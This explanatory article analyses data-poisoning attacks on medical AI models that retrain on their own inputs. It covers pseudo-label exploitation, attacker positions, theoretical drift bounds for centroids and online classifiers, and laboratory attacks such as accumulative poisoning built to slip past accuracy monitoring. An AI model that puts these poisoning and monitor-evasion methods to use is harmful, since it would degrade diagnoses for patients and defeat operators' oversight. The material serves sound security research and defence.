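# Malicious performance drift in medical AI models that retrain on unfiltered inputs

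## How a medical model can be retrained on the inputs it receives

Malicious performance drift is a decline in a deployed AI model's performance that an attacker causes on purpose. If a system stores the inputs users send it, labels them and retrains the model on them, an attacker may be able to influence the model's output for later patients just by submitting inputs, without breaking into the system. Researchers call the general technique data poisoning, which means deliberately influencing the data a model learns from to change its behaviour. For medical devices, this scenario is a hypothesis about a possible design, not a description of an incident.

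A medical model of this sort is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. For example, a model might read chest X-rays and return a probability of pneumonia. During training, developers supply many X-rays with known diagnoses, called labels, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters until the predictions are close to the labels. During inference, the trained model receives a new X-ray without a label and returns a prediction. Both the X-ray and the prediction pass through the inference endpoint, which may be a web service, a function in the hospital's viewing software or a direct connection from a scanner.

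A locked model keeps the same parameters throughout its use, regardless of the inputs it receives. An adaptive model's parameters change during use, continuously or at intervals, without a person deciding on each change. A maker can also collect inputs from a locked model, retrain it in-house and ship a new version. Poisoned inputs can affect that version too, but staff must approve it before it reaches patients.

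The reason to retrain a model is that its performance tends to decay. De Almeida, Messiou and colleagues (2025) point out in *Medical machine learning operations* that in radiology, a new scanner or a changed imaging protocol can be enough to affect a model. However, they call the need for retraining speculative and state that no commercial product in their field implements continuous validation. The retraining loop described below therefore comes from the engineering literature, and finding out whether any authorised device runs one would require checking the regulatory record.

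### One X-ray through the loop

A hospital takes a chest X-ray of a patient with a cough. If the model runs on a remote server, hospital software removes the patient's name and sends the image there. De Almeida and colleagues note that the image can be stolen or tampered with on the way. If the model runs inside the hospital, the image stays there. Either way, the model returns a prediction, say a 0.82 probability of pneumonia, and a radiologist confirms or rejects it before anyone acts on it. If the model is locked and no data is collected, the X-ray is not used for retraining.

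In a retraining loop, the software also stores a copy of the image it receives, typically with the prediction, the time and the sending account. Once the copy has a label, a selection step determines whether it goes into the next update. A program may discard unreadable files and duplicates, and it may mix the new cases with older ones that specialists annotated under controlled conditions. This step includes data gating, the checks that determine whether an input may enter the retraining data.

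A measured fall in performance can trigger an update, with or without a person's involvement, and so can the arrival of enough new data. HSCC's *Health Industry Cybersecurity* (2023), a paper from a coalition of US health-care organisations, recommended such triggers to offset declining performance.

The update itself is arithmetic. In its simplest form, for n selected images x with labels y, it reads:

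new parameters = old parameters − η × (1/n) × Σ gradient of loss(prediction for xᵢ, yᵢ)

The loss measures how far a prediction is from its label, the gradient gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and η sets the size of the step. Every term of the sum includes a label yᵢ, so an image without a label contributes no term. In ordinary supervised training, stored images therefore have no effect on the model until they are labelled, however many there are. The exceptions are methods that learn from unlabelled data. One of these is test-time adaptation, which adjusts a model to the unlabelled inputs it receives while in use.

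If a fraction α of the n images comes from the attacker (the attack share), the training step equals (1 − α) times the average update from the genuine images plus α times the average update from the attacker's. A small attack share can matter if each poisoned image produces a large update, and a large share can be harmless if its updates have no consistent direction.

Finally, the new parameters replace the old ones. A careful operator first runs a release test, a comparison that the updated model must pass before it is used. Without one, the altered model immediately processes the next patient with a cough. The system stores that patient's image too, and if the altered model's prediction becomes the label, an error from one round becomes training data for the next.

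### Where the labels come from

The easiest label to obtain is a pseudo-label, which the system takes from the model's own prediction. If an attacker submits a beach photograph and the model returns 0.70 for pneumonia, a rule that rounds this to "pneumonia" sets the label to 1. With the usual loss function, the push on the model's output score equals the label minus the prediction, here 0.30 toward pneumonia. If the system had stored 0.70 as the label, the difference would be zero and the photograph would exert no push on the first step. Many pipelines keep only confident predictions, and a prediction of 0.98 leaves a push of only 0.02 unless the training program distorts the image before showing it to the model again. One poisoned pseudo-label therefore often has little effect, so the attacker needs many of them or errors that accumulate over several rounds.

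The attack taxonomy from the US standards institute, NIST (2025), distinguishes attackers who control the labels of their poisoned samples from attackers who do not. A pseudo-label loop falls between the two, because the model assigns the labels but an endpoint that returns predictions lets the attacker see in advance what label an image is likely to get. The attacker can submit many images and keep sending the kind that the model gets wrong.

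Pseudo-labels can also harm a model when there is no attacker. De Almeida and colleagues warn that models trained on annotations from other models can undergo "model collapse" and underperform. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) uses the term more narrowly, mainly for generative models, which produce text or images, and distinguishes collapse from poisoning, in which an adversary crafts the samples. A model that retrains on its own predictions may get worse without an attack, and its decline could look much like the result of one, making the cause harder to identify.

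User corrections give an attacker more control, because anyone who can mark a prediction as wrong and enter the right answer controls both the image and its label. *AI Integrity* (2026), a report on hidden behaviours in AI models, says that attackers could gradually shift the behaviour of systems that learn from user feedback by manipulating that feedback, without compromising anything internal. The report presents this as a possibility, not an experimental finding. For medical models, the risk depends on who can submit corrections. Anyone can do so in a public app with a "wrong result" button, but if a reporting system accepts corrections only from the responsible radiologist, an attacker must be that radiologist or impersonate them.

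Labels taken from later clinical records are the hardest for outsiders to influence. The system uses the patient's identity to match a stored X-ray with a biopsy, discharge diagnosis or follow-up scan from weeks or months later. A holiday photograph from an anonymous account has no patient record to match, so unless the matching goes wrong, it gets no label and is left out of retraining. However, clinical records also have gaps. For models that forecast risk, de Almeida and colleagues propose that a high-risk prediction should lead to confirmatory tests, which supply the data for evaluation. Patients whom the model wrongly rates as safe get fewer of these tests, so its errors on them are discovered late or never.

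### Who could reach the endpoint

NIST calls the ability to submit queries to a model and read its answers "query access". An attacker with query access to a locked model can try to fool individual predictions, extract information or overload the service. Poisoning requires what NIST calls "training data control". A retraining loop turns query access into training data control, because a query becomes a training example once the system has stored, labelled and selected it. *Towards a Robust and Trustworthy Machine Learning System Development* (Xiong, Buffett and colleagues, 2021) lists poisoning during retraining as an attack surface separate from the original training set. MITRE, a US research organisation, keeps a public catalogue of attack techniques called ATLAS. A copy of its text held by CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, describes legitimate access to an inference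 interface as one way to introduce data that erodes a model's integrity.

How much an attacker can do depends on the position from which the inputs come.

| Position | What the person can submit | Labels the person can influence |
|---|---|---|
| Outsider with an account | Any file that the endpoint accepts | Pseudo-labels, by choice of image; corrections, if the account permits them |
| Patient | Their own scans or measurements, chiefly through phone apps and home devices | Pseudo-labels; whatever they report about themselves |
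| Insider | Images tied to real patient records | Potentially all three sources |
| Someone who controls a sensor or connected system | Altered versions of genuine cases, possibly in volume | Pseudo-labels; true diagnoses attached to false images |

If an attacker alters images on their way from the scanner, a correct biopsy result is paired with an incorrect image, and the training set gains a mislabelled case. In *Systems-Theoretic and Data-Driven Security Analysis in ML-enabled Medical Devices*, Mitra, Hallajiyan and colleagues (2025) assessed 15 authorised devices on paper and judged 11 susceptible to false data. They considered the model type and known weaknesses in the surrounding equipment (image archives, endoscope cameras, mobile phones, cloud interfaces). The study focused on wrong predictions at the moment of use and did not include attacks on devices in service. A model that retrains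 would have the same entry points, but false data could affect it beyond a single prediction.

Insiders appear in most accounts of the threat. *Health Industry Cybersecurity* lists them alongside hostile states and unscrupulous competitors. *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* opens with a hypothetical insider who, through routine contributions, adds about 250 images to a training set of a million, or 0.025 per cent. The radiology model then misses early lung cancers in certain demographic groups. An outsider who steals credentials can sometimes gain the same access as an insider. *Towards Secure MLOps* (2025), a survey of attacks on automated machine-learning pipelines, describes how a single misconfiguration can lead to stolen credentials and poisoned training data. The attacker can then bypass the endpoint and any checks on it.

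Attackers also differ in how much they know about the system. Xiong and colleagues use the standard scale: a white-box attacker knows everything, including the training data and parameters; a grey-box attacker knows part, such as the architecture but not the parameters; and a black-box attacker knows only the general sort of data and task. An outsider with an account usually starts as a black-box attacker. They also don't know whether the model is retrained on its inputs, how often, or where the labels come from, which these categories do not capture well. Without that knowledge, they may flood an endpoint whose data is never used for retraining.

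NIST distinguishes attacks that aim to make a system unreliable for its users in general (availability attacks) from those that aim to produce particular predictions that suit the attacker (integrity attacks). Broad malicious performance drift is an availability attack. An insider who tries to make the model miss one disease in one group is carrying out an integrity attack. MITRE's *Erode AI Model Integrity*, an entry in the ATLAS catalogue, adds a motive that doesn't require clinical harm, which is to lower confidence in the system so that its owner spends money on repairs and goes back to doing the work by hand.

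### Unrelated and crafted inputs

Unrelated inputs are data outside the model's intended domain, such as the beach photograph. They take almost no skill to produce, and a simple check can often detect them. Crafted inputs are harder to filter because they look like genuine cases, but they are designed to change the model's behaviour in a way the attacker chooses. Producing them requires medical images, or convincing imitations, and some idea of how the model responds. HSCC describes a scenario in which an attacker mixes images of tumours into the data meant to represent "no cancer", and the trained model then returns negative results for patients with tumours.

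Crafted inputs could clearly do harm, but the harm from unrelated inputs is less obvious, because a flexible model can in principle learn to handle images of beaches without changing how it handles images of lungs. Unrelated inputs could still do damage in several ways, and a given system may be vulnerable to only some of them.

Wrong labels are the most direct way to corrupt a model through retraining. A photograph labelled "pneumonia" trains the model to associate the photograph's edges, textures and brightness with disease. This harms patients only to the extent that the network represents their X-rays with the same features.

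An attacker can also shift the balance of classes in the training data. Suppose an update uses 900 genuine images, 90 of which show pneumonia, and an attacker adds 100 photographs that all receive the label "no pneumonia". The added photographs make up 10 per cent of the data, and the proportion of pneumonia images falls from 10 to 9 per cent. A model that learns the new proportion becomes slightly less likely to report the disease. Repeating the attack or adding more photographs would strengthen the effect, but rebalancing the classes during data selection could cancel it.

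Many image models also rescale their internal signals by subtracting a mean and dividing by a measure of spread, both estimated from incoming data. If an internal signal averages 0.50 on X-rays and 0.70 on photographs, inputs that are 10 per cent photographs move the estimated mean to 0.52, and the model then rescales every genuine X-ray using the wrong mean. This route needs no labels, but it works only if the system recomputes these statistics from the data it receives.

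Retraining can also make a model forget. When developers fine-tune a model only on recent data that differ too much from the original training set, its performance on the original cases can drop. De Almeida and colleagues call this "catastrophic forgetting" and treat it as an ordinary hazard of updating, not as the result of an attack. Unrelated inputs differ from the original data about as much as any data can. Mixing older cases into each update helps counter the effect.

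Lastly, unusual inputs can set off a false alarm that leads to unnecessary retraining. A monitor that compares this week's inputs with last year's would register a large number of photographs as a change in the patient population, and in an automated pipeline that signal can start a retraining run. The alarm itself is harmless, but the update could do damage because it uses whatever data is in storage at the time.

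Junk inputs do harm even when the model never gets worse. MITRE's *Erode Dataset Integrity* covers poisoning part of a dataset so that people trust it less and waste effort correcting it. Holiday pictures in a hospital's research archive fit this description well.

### Evasion, backdoors and ordinary drift

In an evasion attack, an attacker alters one input so that the model misinterprets it. The model's parameters do not change, so the next patient is unaffected. If the system later trains on the altered image, the same image can also be used to shift the parameters. However, fooling the model with an image does not show that the image will shift its parameters, because that requires influencing an average over many inputs.

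A backdoor changes the model's parameters so that it fails only when an input carries a particular trigger, such as a small mark in the corner. NIST notes that backdoor attacks require control of both training and test data, since the attacker must plant the trigger in both. A general accuracy test can miss a backdoor because performance on ordinary cases stays normal, but it is designed to detect a broad decline. *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* reports that 100 to 500 samples are enough to create a backdoor, regardless of the size of the dataset. That figure does not apply to general performance drift, where the poisoned cases must outweigh what the model learns about the same patients from genuine cases.

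Ordinary drift happens without anyone intending it. A new scanner changes how images look, a winter epidemic changes how common pneumonia is, and a revised diagnostic standard changes what counts as a case. Each can lower the performance of a locked model, whose parameters stay fixed as conditions change. RAPS's *FDA seeks input on evaluating AI-enabled medical devices* reports a similar list from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which adds changes in infrastructure and user behaviour. An adaptive model can also get worse when it is updated on honest but unrepresentative data. HSCC recommends periodic retraining as a remedy for drift and, in the same passage on change management, lists retraining among its causes. Retraining to correct ordinary drift also gives attackers an opportunity to cause malicious drift.

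The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), a draft guidance marked not for implementation, treats data poisoning, model evasion and performance drift as separate risks that cyber threats can affect. Under performance drift, it includes an attacker who slightly shifts the input data over time. This covers more than attacks through retraining, because shifted inputs can also spoil the predictions of a locked model, which doesn't retrain. The damage to a locked model's predictions ends when the false inputs stop, but after a poisoned update it continues until somebody restores an earlier version.

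### What must hold for the attack to work

*Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026), which maps attacks on a health-care system built around a language model, gives three preconditions for poisoning the model: access to the training pipeline or data, scheduled retraining, or a lack of data filtering. The paper joins them with "or". For an attacker who has nothing except the endpoint they have to hold together, and several others with them:

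1. The attacker can send enough inputs to the endpoint without losing access.
2. The system stores those inputs as candidates for training.
3. Something gives them labels that serve the attacker, or the update method learns from unlabelled data.
4. The inputs pass data gating and selection.
5. Their attack share and their pull per case are large enough to move the parameters against the genuine and older data in the same update.
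6. The movement worsens predictions for real patients, and not merely for more photographs.
7. The updated model replaces the old one, either because it passes the release test or because there is none.
8. Nobody detects the decline and restores an earlier version before it affects care.

The attack fails if any of these eight conditions fails. If the conditions were independent and each had even odds, all eight would hold about once in 256 cases, but they are unlikely to be independent. A maker that uses pseudo-labels to save clinicians' time may also do less filtering, release testing and monitoring, so conditions 3, 4, 7 and 8 could well hold together. An insider with access to patient records starts with the first three conditions largely met.

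## What mathematical analysis says about poisoning a learning stream

Theorists have mostly studied whether an attacker's inputs can move a model's parameters against the pull of the genuine data, which is one of several conditions for a successful attack. They assume that the inputs reach the update, and they replace the medical model with one simple enough to analyse, such as a stored average or a straight boundary between two classes. Their results are exact for these simple models, and include how far the parameters can move and what share of the inputs the attacker must supply to move them that far.

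The usual set-up is a stream. At step t the model has parameters θₜ, an item zₜ arrives, and an update rule f produces the next parameters:

θₜ₊₁ = f(θₜ, zₜ)

An item may be an input alone or an input with its label, and a gradient step is one example of the update rule f. Genuine items all come from the same unchanging population of cases, and the attacker controls some of the other items. An attacker on a stream can choose when to act and may be able to watch how the model responds before sending the next item, whereas someone who corrupts a fixed training set acts once, before training starts.

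### A stored mean under attack

Suppose a program stores the mean of some measurement in healthy people and flags values that lie far from it. Set the true mean at 0 and measure everything in standard deviations (SD), the usual unit of spread. If healthy values follow a bell curve, 99.7 per cent of them lie within 3 SD of the mean. After each batch of new values, the program moves its stored mean m a fraction λ of the way towards the batch's mean b:

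new m = m + λ(b − m)

The attacker supplies a share e of each batch, and all of the attacker's values lie d SD from the true mean. Genuine values average 0, so the expected batch mean is

b = (1 − e) × 0 + e × d = ed

The stored mean stops moving when it equals the batch mean b, so it settles at ed, where e is the attack share and d is the distance of the attack inputs from the clean mean. An attack share of 5 per cent at 10 SD shifts it by 0.5 SD. The fraction λ affects only the speed. If λ is 0.1, the mean has moved 0.33 SD after ten batches and 0.45 SD after 22. The formula doesn't limit d, so without data gating even a tiny attack share can shift the mean by any amount. At 1,000 SD, the same 5 per cent would shift it by 50 SD.

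Now let the program accept only inputs within r = 3 SD of its current mean. The attacker does best by sending values at the edge of the accepted range, m + r. As the mean moves, the edge moves with it, and the next values can lie further out. To keep the algebra short, treat every genuine value as if it were exactly 0. The expected batch mean is then e(m + r), and the stored mean settles where

m = e(m + r)
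m(1 − e) = er
m = er / (1 − e)

At an attack share of 5 per cent, this gives 0.15 / 0.95, or 0.16 SD. At 40 per cent it gives 1.2 / 0.6, or 2 SD.

At 50 per cent the formula gives 3 SD, which puts the genuine values on the edge of the accepted range. At 60 per cent it gives 4.5 SD, but the stored mean never settles there. With λ at 0.1, it passes 3 SD after 27 batches, and from then on the program rejects the genuine values. Every accepted input now comes from the attacker, so the batch mean is always m + r, and the stored mean keeps moving by λr, or 0.3 SD, with each batch, without limit.

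Real healthy values are spread out, which makes the drift worse at high attack shares. When the stored mean has reached 2 SD, the accepted range runs from −1 to 5 SD, so the program rejects the lowest 16 per cent of healthy values, which would have pulled the mean back hardest. If genuine values follow a bell curve, their average backward pull peaks at about 1.45 SD, when the mean has moved about 2.1 SD. The mean can settle only if 3e / (1 − e), where e is the attack share, is below that peak, so e must be under about 33 per cent. The result of 2 SD at 40 per cent therefore depends on treating genuine data as a single point. With a realistic spread, an attacker with 40 per cent of the data could move the mean indefinitely.

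Measuring the 3 SD from a fixed point, such as the mean of a verified set of cases, removes the problem, because the attacker's values can never be more than r from that point. The expected batch mean is er, and the stored mean settles there. Even if every input came from the attacker, the shift would not exceed 3 SD.

| Attack share | No check, attack at 10 SD | Moving reference, genuine data as a point | Moving reference, genuine data as a bell curve | Fixed reference |
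|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.50 SD | 0.16 SD | 0.16 SD | 0.15 SD |
| 20% | 2.00 SD | 0.75 SD | 0.80 SD | 0.60 SD |
| 30% | 3.00 SD | 1.29 SD | 1.53 SD | 0.90 SD |
| 40% | 4.00 SD | 2.00 SD | no limit | 1.20 SD |
| 60% | 6.00 SD | no limit | no limit | 1.80 SD |

The size of a shift in the mean does not measure the harm to patients. If the program flags values more than 3 SD from its stored mean, it wrongly flags 0.27 per cent of healthy people before the attack. A shift of 0.16 SD raises that to 0.30 per cent, which hardly anyone would notice, and a shift of 1.2 SD raises it to 3.6 per cent. The program also starts to miss abnormal values in the direction the mean has moved.

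A program with a fixed reference cannot fully adapt to a large genuine change. Suppose a hospital buys a new analyser that reads 4 SD higher for everyone. The program then rejects 84 per cent of the genuine values, and its stored mean can never reach the correct new level. With a moving reference, the accepted 16 per cent would gradually pull the mean up until the program worked again. An operator who uses a fixed reference has to reset it by hand when conditions really change, and needs verified cases to tell when that has happened.

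### How far a centroid can drift

Kloft and Laskov (2012), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, analysed the same kind of learner in any number of dimensions. Their detector stores the average, or centroid, of its training points, flags any new point further from it than a fixed radius r, and retrains on the points it accepts. Security software has used such detectors to spot unusual network traffic. They assume the attacker knows the algorithm and the training data. The attacker can send new points, as an outsider with an account at an inference endpoint could, but cannot change or delete existing data.

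The attacker in this analysis aims to make the detector accept one chosen point that it currently flags, which is a narrower aim than general performance drift. A medical equivalent would be to make one kind of abnormal scan pass as normal. Kloft and Laskov measured progress by the displacement D, the distance in radii that the centroid has moved towards the chosen point. They proved that the attacker gains most at each step by placing the new point at the edge of the accepted region, in the direction of the chosen point.

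The result depends on how much the detector remembers. If it started with n points and keeps everything, the i-th attack point moves the centroid by about 1/(n + i) of a radius, and these shrinking steps add up to

D ≤ ln(1 + i/n)

where ln is the natural logarithm. Turned round, the attacker needs at least n(exp(D) − 1) points. With 1,000 initial points, moving the centroid by one radius takes about 1,700 attack points, two radii take 6,400 and three take 19,000. Kloft and Laskov credit Nelson and Joseph (2006) with first showing this exponential growth. It protects the detector well, but a detector that never forgets is slow to follow real changes, and following them is the reason to retrain.

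If the detector instead keeps a fixed number n of points and discards one whenever it accepts another, each attack point moves the centroid by a full 1/n of a radius:

D = i/n

Moving the centroid three radii now takes 3,000 attack points instead of 19,000. The formula is exact when the detector in effect discards a copy of the average, and Kloft and Laskov found similar results for discarding the oldest point or a random one. In simulations with 100 stored points, the centroid still moved in proportion to the number of attack points when the detector discarded the stored point nearest to the new one, a rule they had expected to help because it keeps the stored data varied. The centroid also moved faster as the number of dimensions rose from 2 to 100, which is a concern for medical images because models usually represent them with many features.

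All this assumes that every new point comes from the attacker. When the attacker supplies only a share e, the expected displacement after i arrivals is

D = [1 − (1 − (1 − e)/n)^i] × e / (1 − e)

The part in square brackets climbs from 0 towards 1, so the displacement never exceeds e / (1 − e) radii. Multiplied by r, this equals the er / (1 − e) found for the stored mean. At an attack share of 5 per cent, the limit is 0.053 radii. With n at 1,000, the centroid covers nine-tenths of that distance after about 2,400 arrivals, about 120 of them from the attacker. Continuing the attack after that gains almost nothing, because the limit depends on the attack share, and the number of poisoned inputs affects only how soon the centroid approaches it.

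The formula stays finite for every share below 100 per cent because it assumes that the detector always accepts genuine points, however far the centroid has moved. Kloft and Laskov then dropped this assumption and found, as in the bell-curve calculation above, that the drift speeds up once genuine points fall outside the radius. Their remedy is a cap on false alarms. If the detector rejects more than a fraction a of genuine points, the operator restores an earlier, safe state. The limit on displacement then becomes

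D ≤ (e + a(1 − e)) / ((1 − e)(1 − a))

At a 5 per cent attack share and a cap of 0.5 per cent, this is 0.058 radii, barely more than before. The proof assumes that the genuine data are symmetric around the starting centroid along the direction of attack. In practice, the operator must also know which rejected points were genuine, which for medical data requires verified cases.

This analysis keeps the radius fixed. Kloft and Laskov point out that updating it from the data would give attackers a second way to poison the model. In the stored-mean example, unrelated inputs could widen the limit without being aimed, as long as they lie far from normal. If 5 per cent of inputs lie 10 SD from the mean, half above and half below, the mean does not change. But the variance (the square of the SD) rises to 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 100 = 5.95, so the recomputed SD is 2.4 times the old one. A limit of 3 SD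 then equals 7.3 original SDs, and many abnormal values pass.

In the preprint of the same paper, Kloft and Laskov (2010) also tested the formula on 2,950 ordinary web requests and 20 types of attack code. They calculated that an attacker would need to control between 5.5 and 15.2 per cent of the traffic, depending on the type of attack. For one type with a predicted threshold of 15.2 per cent, a simulated attack failed at 14 per cent and succeeded at 16. The formula predicted the outcome well, but the thresholds do not apply to medicine. They were low because the attack requests lay only 0.06 to 0.18 radii outside the accepted region. To reach a target one full radius outside it, an attacker would need to control half of the data.

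### When poisoned items do the most damage

Unlike a centroid, a diagnostic model learns from labelled cases. In *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning*, Wang and Chaudhuri (2018) studied linear classifiers, which multiply each feature of an input by a weight, add the results and use the sign of the total to choose between two classes. The weights w are updated by a gradient step after every labelled item. The attacker may alter up to K items in a stream of length T, but must keep every feature within fixed limits. The attacker is assumed to know everything, including the items that have not yet arrived.

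Writing f(w) for the error rate of the classifier with weights w, Wang and Chaudhuri defined two objectives:

semi-online: make f(w_T) as large as possible
fully online: make f(w₁) + f(w₂) + … + f(w_T) as large as possible

In the semi-online setting, only the final classifier matters, as when a maker lets a model learn from a stream, then freezes and releases it. In the fully online setting, every intermediate version matters too, as with an adaptive model that updates continuously.

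The best possible attack is too hard to compute exactly, so Wang and Chaudhuri searched for good attacks by calculating how each item in the stream affects the attacker's objective. They tested these attacks on streams of 400 items from four data sets: artificial two-dimensional points, handwritten 1s and 7s, pictures of sandals and boots, and spam e-mail. The classifiers were more than 90 per cent accurate on clean streams. Except on the artificial points, attacks that used the order of the stream were highly effective, and they lowered accuracy more than attacks that ignored the order or only reversed labels.

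The best time to attack depended on the attacker's objective and on how quickly the learner's steps shrank. When the steps stayed constant or shrank slowly, the search mostly chose items near the end of the stream in the semi-online setting, where the attacker cares only about the final version, and nearer the beginning in the fully online setting, where the attacker wants every version to perform badly. The stored mean helps to explain this difference. With λ at 0.1, the newest batch has a weight of 0.1, while a batch from 20 updates earlier has a weight of only 0.012. When the steps shrank quickly, later items hardly moved the classifier, and the search chose the start of the stream in both settings. It follows that if a medical model learns in steady steps and is then frozen for release, the last data before the freeze need the closest checking.

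The semi-online setting was easier to attack than the fully online one, and classifiers whose step sizes shrank quickly were the most vulnerable. Wang and Chaudhuri conjecture that both conditions make the classifier depend heavily on a few items. They suggest averaging recent versions of the weights as a defence but did not test it. A 2019 study examined defences for online learning.

Wang and Chaudhuri's analysis also indicates that an attacker does not need to control labels to poison a linear classifier. The gradient of the loss depends on the label and the features only through their product, so reversing the sign of every feature has the same effect as reversing the label. Wang and Chaudhuri therefore altered only the features, which did not weaken the attack. For tables of numbers centred on zero, secure labels alone give little protection. This is less clear for X-rays, because the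 reversed features may not correspond to any image that could exist.

### Planning an attack without knowing the future

A real attacker does not know which patients will come in next week. Zhang, Zhu and Lessard (2019), in *Online Data Poisoning Attacks*, dropped the assumption of perfect foresight by treating the attack as a problem in optimal control, the branch of mathematics that engineers use to steer machines through unpredictable disturbances. At each step the attacker sees the current parameters θₜ and the genuine item zₜ that has just arrived, and replaces it with an altered item aₜ. The step has a cost:

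costₜ = c × (distance of θₜ from the attacker's goal) + (size of the change from zₜ to aₜ)

The constant c measures how much the attacker values damage compared with the effort or risk of altering data. The attacker tries to minimise the expected total, cost₀ + γ cost₁ + γ² cost₂ + …, where γ is slightly below 1 so that later costs count for less. This is a Markov decision process, a decision problem in which the next state depends only on the current state and the action taken. Here the state consists of the model and the incoming item. The solution is a policy, a rule that gives the best alteration for every state.

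An attacker may aim for a particular set of parameters, a backdoor or the greatest distance from a good model. The last goal is closest to malicious performance drift, but the experiments tested only attacks towards chosen parameters.

Since the attacker does not know the true population of genuine items, Zhang and colleagues have the attacker estimate it from the items seen so far. In one of their two methods, the attacker plans many steps ahead, carries out only the first, and then plans again with the new information. They proved that an attacker who works from a fixed estimate pays at most this much more than one who knows the population:

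extra cost ≤ γCε / (1 − γ)²

Here C is the highest possible cost of a single step, and ε measures the total difference between the estimated and true populations. The guarantee is weak in practice. With γ at 0.99, the value used in the experiments, the bound is 9,900 × Cε, but the total cost of any policy is at most 100 × C. The bound is therefore informative only if ε is below about 0.01, which requires an almost perfect estimate of the population.

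In an artificial experiment, a learner estimated the centres of two groups of numbers while the attacker tried to push the two estimates apart over 500 steps. The total score, where lower is better for the attacker, was 3,643 without an attack. A greedy attacker, who minimised the score at each step separately, reduced it only to 3,372. An attacker who planned ahead reduced it to 1,265, and one who knew the entire future stream reduced it to 1,256. Ten further tests used standard data sets, including breast cancer and fetal heart-rate data. In all seven tests where the planning attacker could plan 80 steps ahead, it matched the attacker who knew the future stream. In the other three, limited computing time allowed it to plan only 20 steps ahead, and its results were worse.

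Unlike greedy attacks, planned attacks made large changes to the data at first to push the model towards the attacker's goal, then small ones to hold it there. A defender who compares incoming data with genuine data would be most likely to notice such an attack at its start.

These results suggest that a model gains very little protection from an attacker's inability to see future items in the stream. The assumption that the attacker can alter every item matters more. It fits someone who controls a scanner, but not an outsider with an account. Wang and Chaudhuri's attacker likewise replaces genuine items, so each poisoned item also removes a correct one. When an attacker can only submit inputs, all the genuine cases stay in the stream, and training on them continues to counteract the poisoning.

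### Proven limits on attackers who adapt

Defenders want a certificate, which is a proven upper limit on the damage that any attacker within stated constraints could do. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025) notes that research on certificates has mainly considered attackers who modify part of a data set once, before training. It introduces a framework for attackers who observe the learning process and adjust their inputs as it goes on, and it uses the resulting certificates to design more robust learning algorithms. Developers fine-tune large models on feedback from users they cannot trust, which motivates the work. The paper illustrates the method on mean estimation and binary classification and leaves extensions to later work. Its certificates therefore cover the same sort of simple learner as the earlier analyses, but with a more realistic attacker.

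### From simple learners to medical models

The biggest difference between these analyses and a medical image model is that a deep network computes its own features and changes them when it retrains. Kloft and Laskov extended their bounds to data transformed into features by a fixed function. A hospital that froze its network and updated only a centroid of the network's features might therefore satisfy the assumptions. If the whole network retrains, the distances between cases change with every update, and "within 3 SD of the mean" no longer describes the same set of images. The formulas also can't be used to calculate how far training on beach photographs would change predictions for lungs. Wang and Chaudhuri left neural networks to future work, so evidence on attacks against them has to come from experiments.

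These models also assume that an item affects the parameters as soon as it arrives, whereas a label that depends on a biopsy may take weeks. A constant delay would not change where the stored mean settles, because that depends on the attack share and the distance, but it would slow the drift and give the operator more time to notice. Pseudo-labels could instead help the attacker, because the bounds assume that genuine data pull the model back, and wrong labels from a drifted model would weaken that pull or even reverse it.

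The analyses also assume that the attacker can see the model's current state. For the stored mean, the advantage this gives can be calculated. An attacker who knows the original mean but cannot follow its movement can keep sending values 3 SD from the original. These shift the mean by the attack share times 3 SD, whether the reference is moving or fixed. At an attack share of 5 per cent, the shift is 0.15 SD, compared with 0.16 SD for an attacker who can follow the mean. At 30 per cent, it is 0.9 SD compared with 1.5 SD, so hiding the model's state helps mainly against attackers who already supply a large part of the data.

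## Laboratory attacks on models that keep learning

Researchers measure the effect of poisoned inputs on a deep network by letting it update on a stream of data that includes poisoned items, then comparing its accuracy on clean images before and after. Most of these experiments use public collections of ordinary photographs, such as CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of object, including cats and lorries, CIFAR-100, which has 100, and ImageNet, which has 1,000. Versions whose names end in "-C" add artificial blur, noise, snow or fog to imitate a change in conditions. None of the images are medical, and poisoned inputs may affect a network that reads X-rays differently.

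### Damage prepared in small steps

An operator who monitors accuracy can stop a model that gets worse gradually. Pang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data*, designed an attack that keeps accuracy nearly level until one update causes a sudden drop. It relies on an approximation that holds for small training steps:

loss on test cases after the step ≈ loss before − β × (gradient on test cases · gradient on the training batch)

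β is the step size, and the dot means multiplying the two gradients entry by entry and adding the results. In a healthy model the two gradients mostly point the same way, so the product is positive and training lowers the loss. During the preparation phase, the attacker's items look like useful training data but move the parameters towards a region where the product is negative for one particular later batch. Training on that batch then makes the model worse, even if every image in it is genuine.

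In the best-known result, a single update cut a network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 82.09 to 27.66 per cent. The network had made 40 clean passes through the data, followed by two in which the attacker prepared the attack, so the attack took up under 5 per cent of the run. However, the experiment simulated federated learning, in which many devices train a shared model and send in gradients instead of data. The attacker altered the gradients directly, which someone who submits images to an inference endpoint cannot do.

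The damage was much smaller when the attacker could alter only images. With changes of up to a tenth of the brightness range per pixel, one poisoned batch lowered accuracy from 83.4 to 80.5 per cent without preparation. With preparation, and with the attacker refining the final batch throughout, accuracy fell from 81.2 to 70.1 per cent. Some variants did slightly more damage but required changing a setting in the training program. In one series, accuracy dropped by 12.0 points when the attacker altered every image in each batch and by 6.2 points when the attacker altered a tenth of them.

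Even in the image version, the attacker could see the model's current parameters and alter genuine training images that kept their correct labels. This describes someone inside the data pipeline better than an outsider with an account. The main measure was the drop after a single step, which does not show how long the damage lasts once clean data returns.

### One poisoned task in a sequence

Pawlak, Twardowski and colleagues studied an attacker with much less knowledge in *Addressing the Devastating Effects of Single-Task Data Poisoning in Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* (2025; published in conference proceedings in 2026). In their continual learning setup, a network learns new classes of object in a series of tasks, without keeping the old images. The attacker supplies the data for one task but cannot see the model and knows nothing about earlier or later tasks. The labels are correct,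 and the poison is a standard image effect such as blur.

Most of the tests used a method called Learning without Forgetting, which penalises the network for changing its earlier answers while it learns new classes. On CIFAR-100, split into six tasks, blurring every image in the fourth task, a tenth of the training data, lowered final accuracy over all classes from 48.8 to 39.1 per cent. Blurring the images from only half of that task's classes lowered it to 39.9 per cent.

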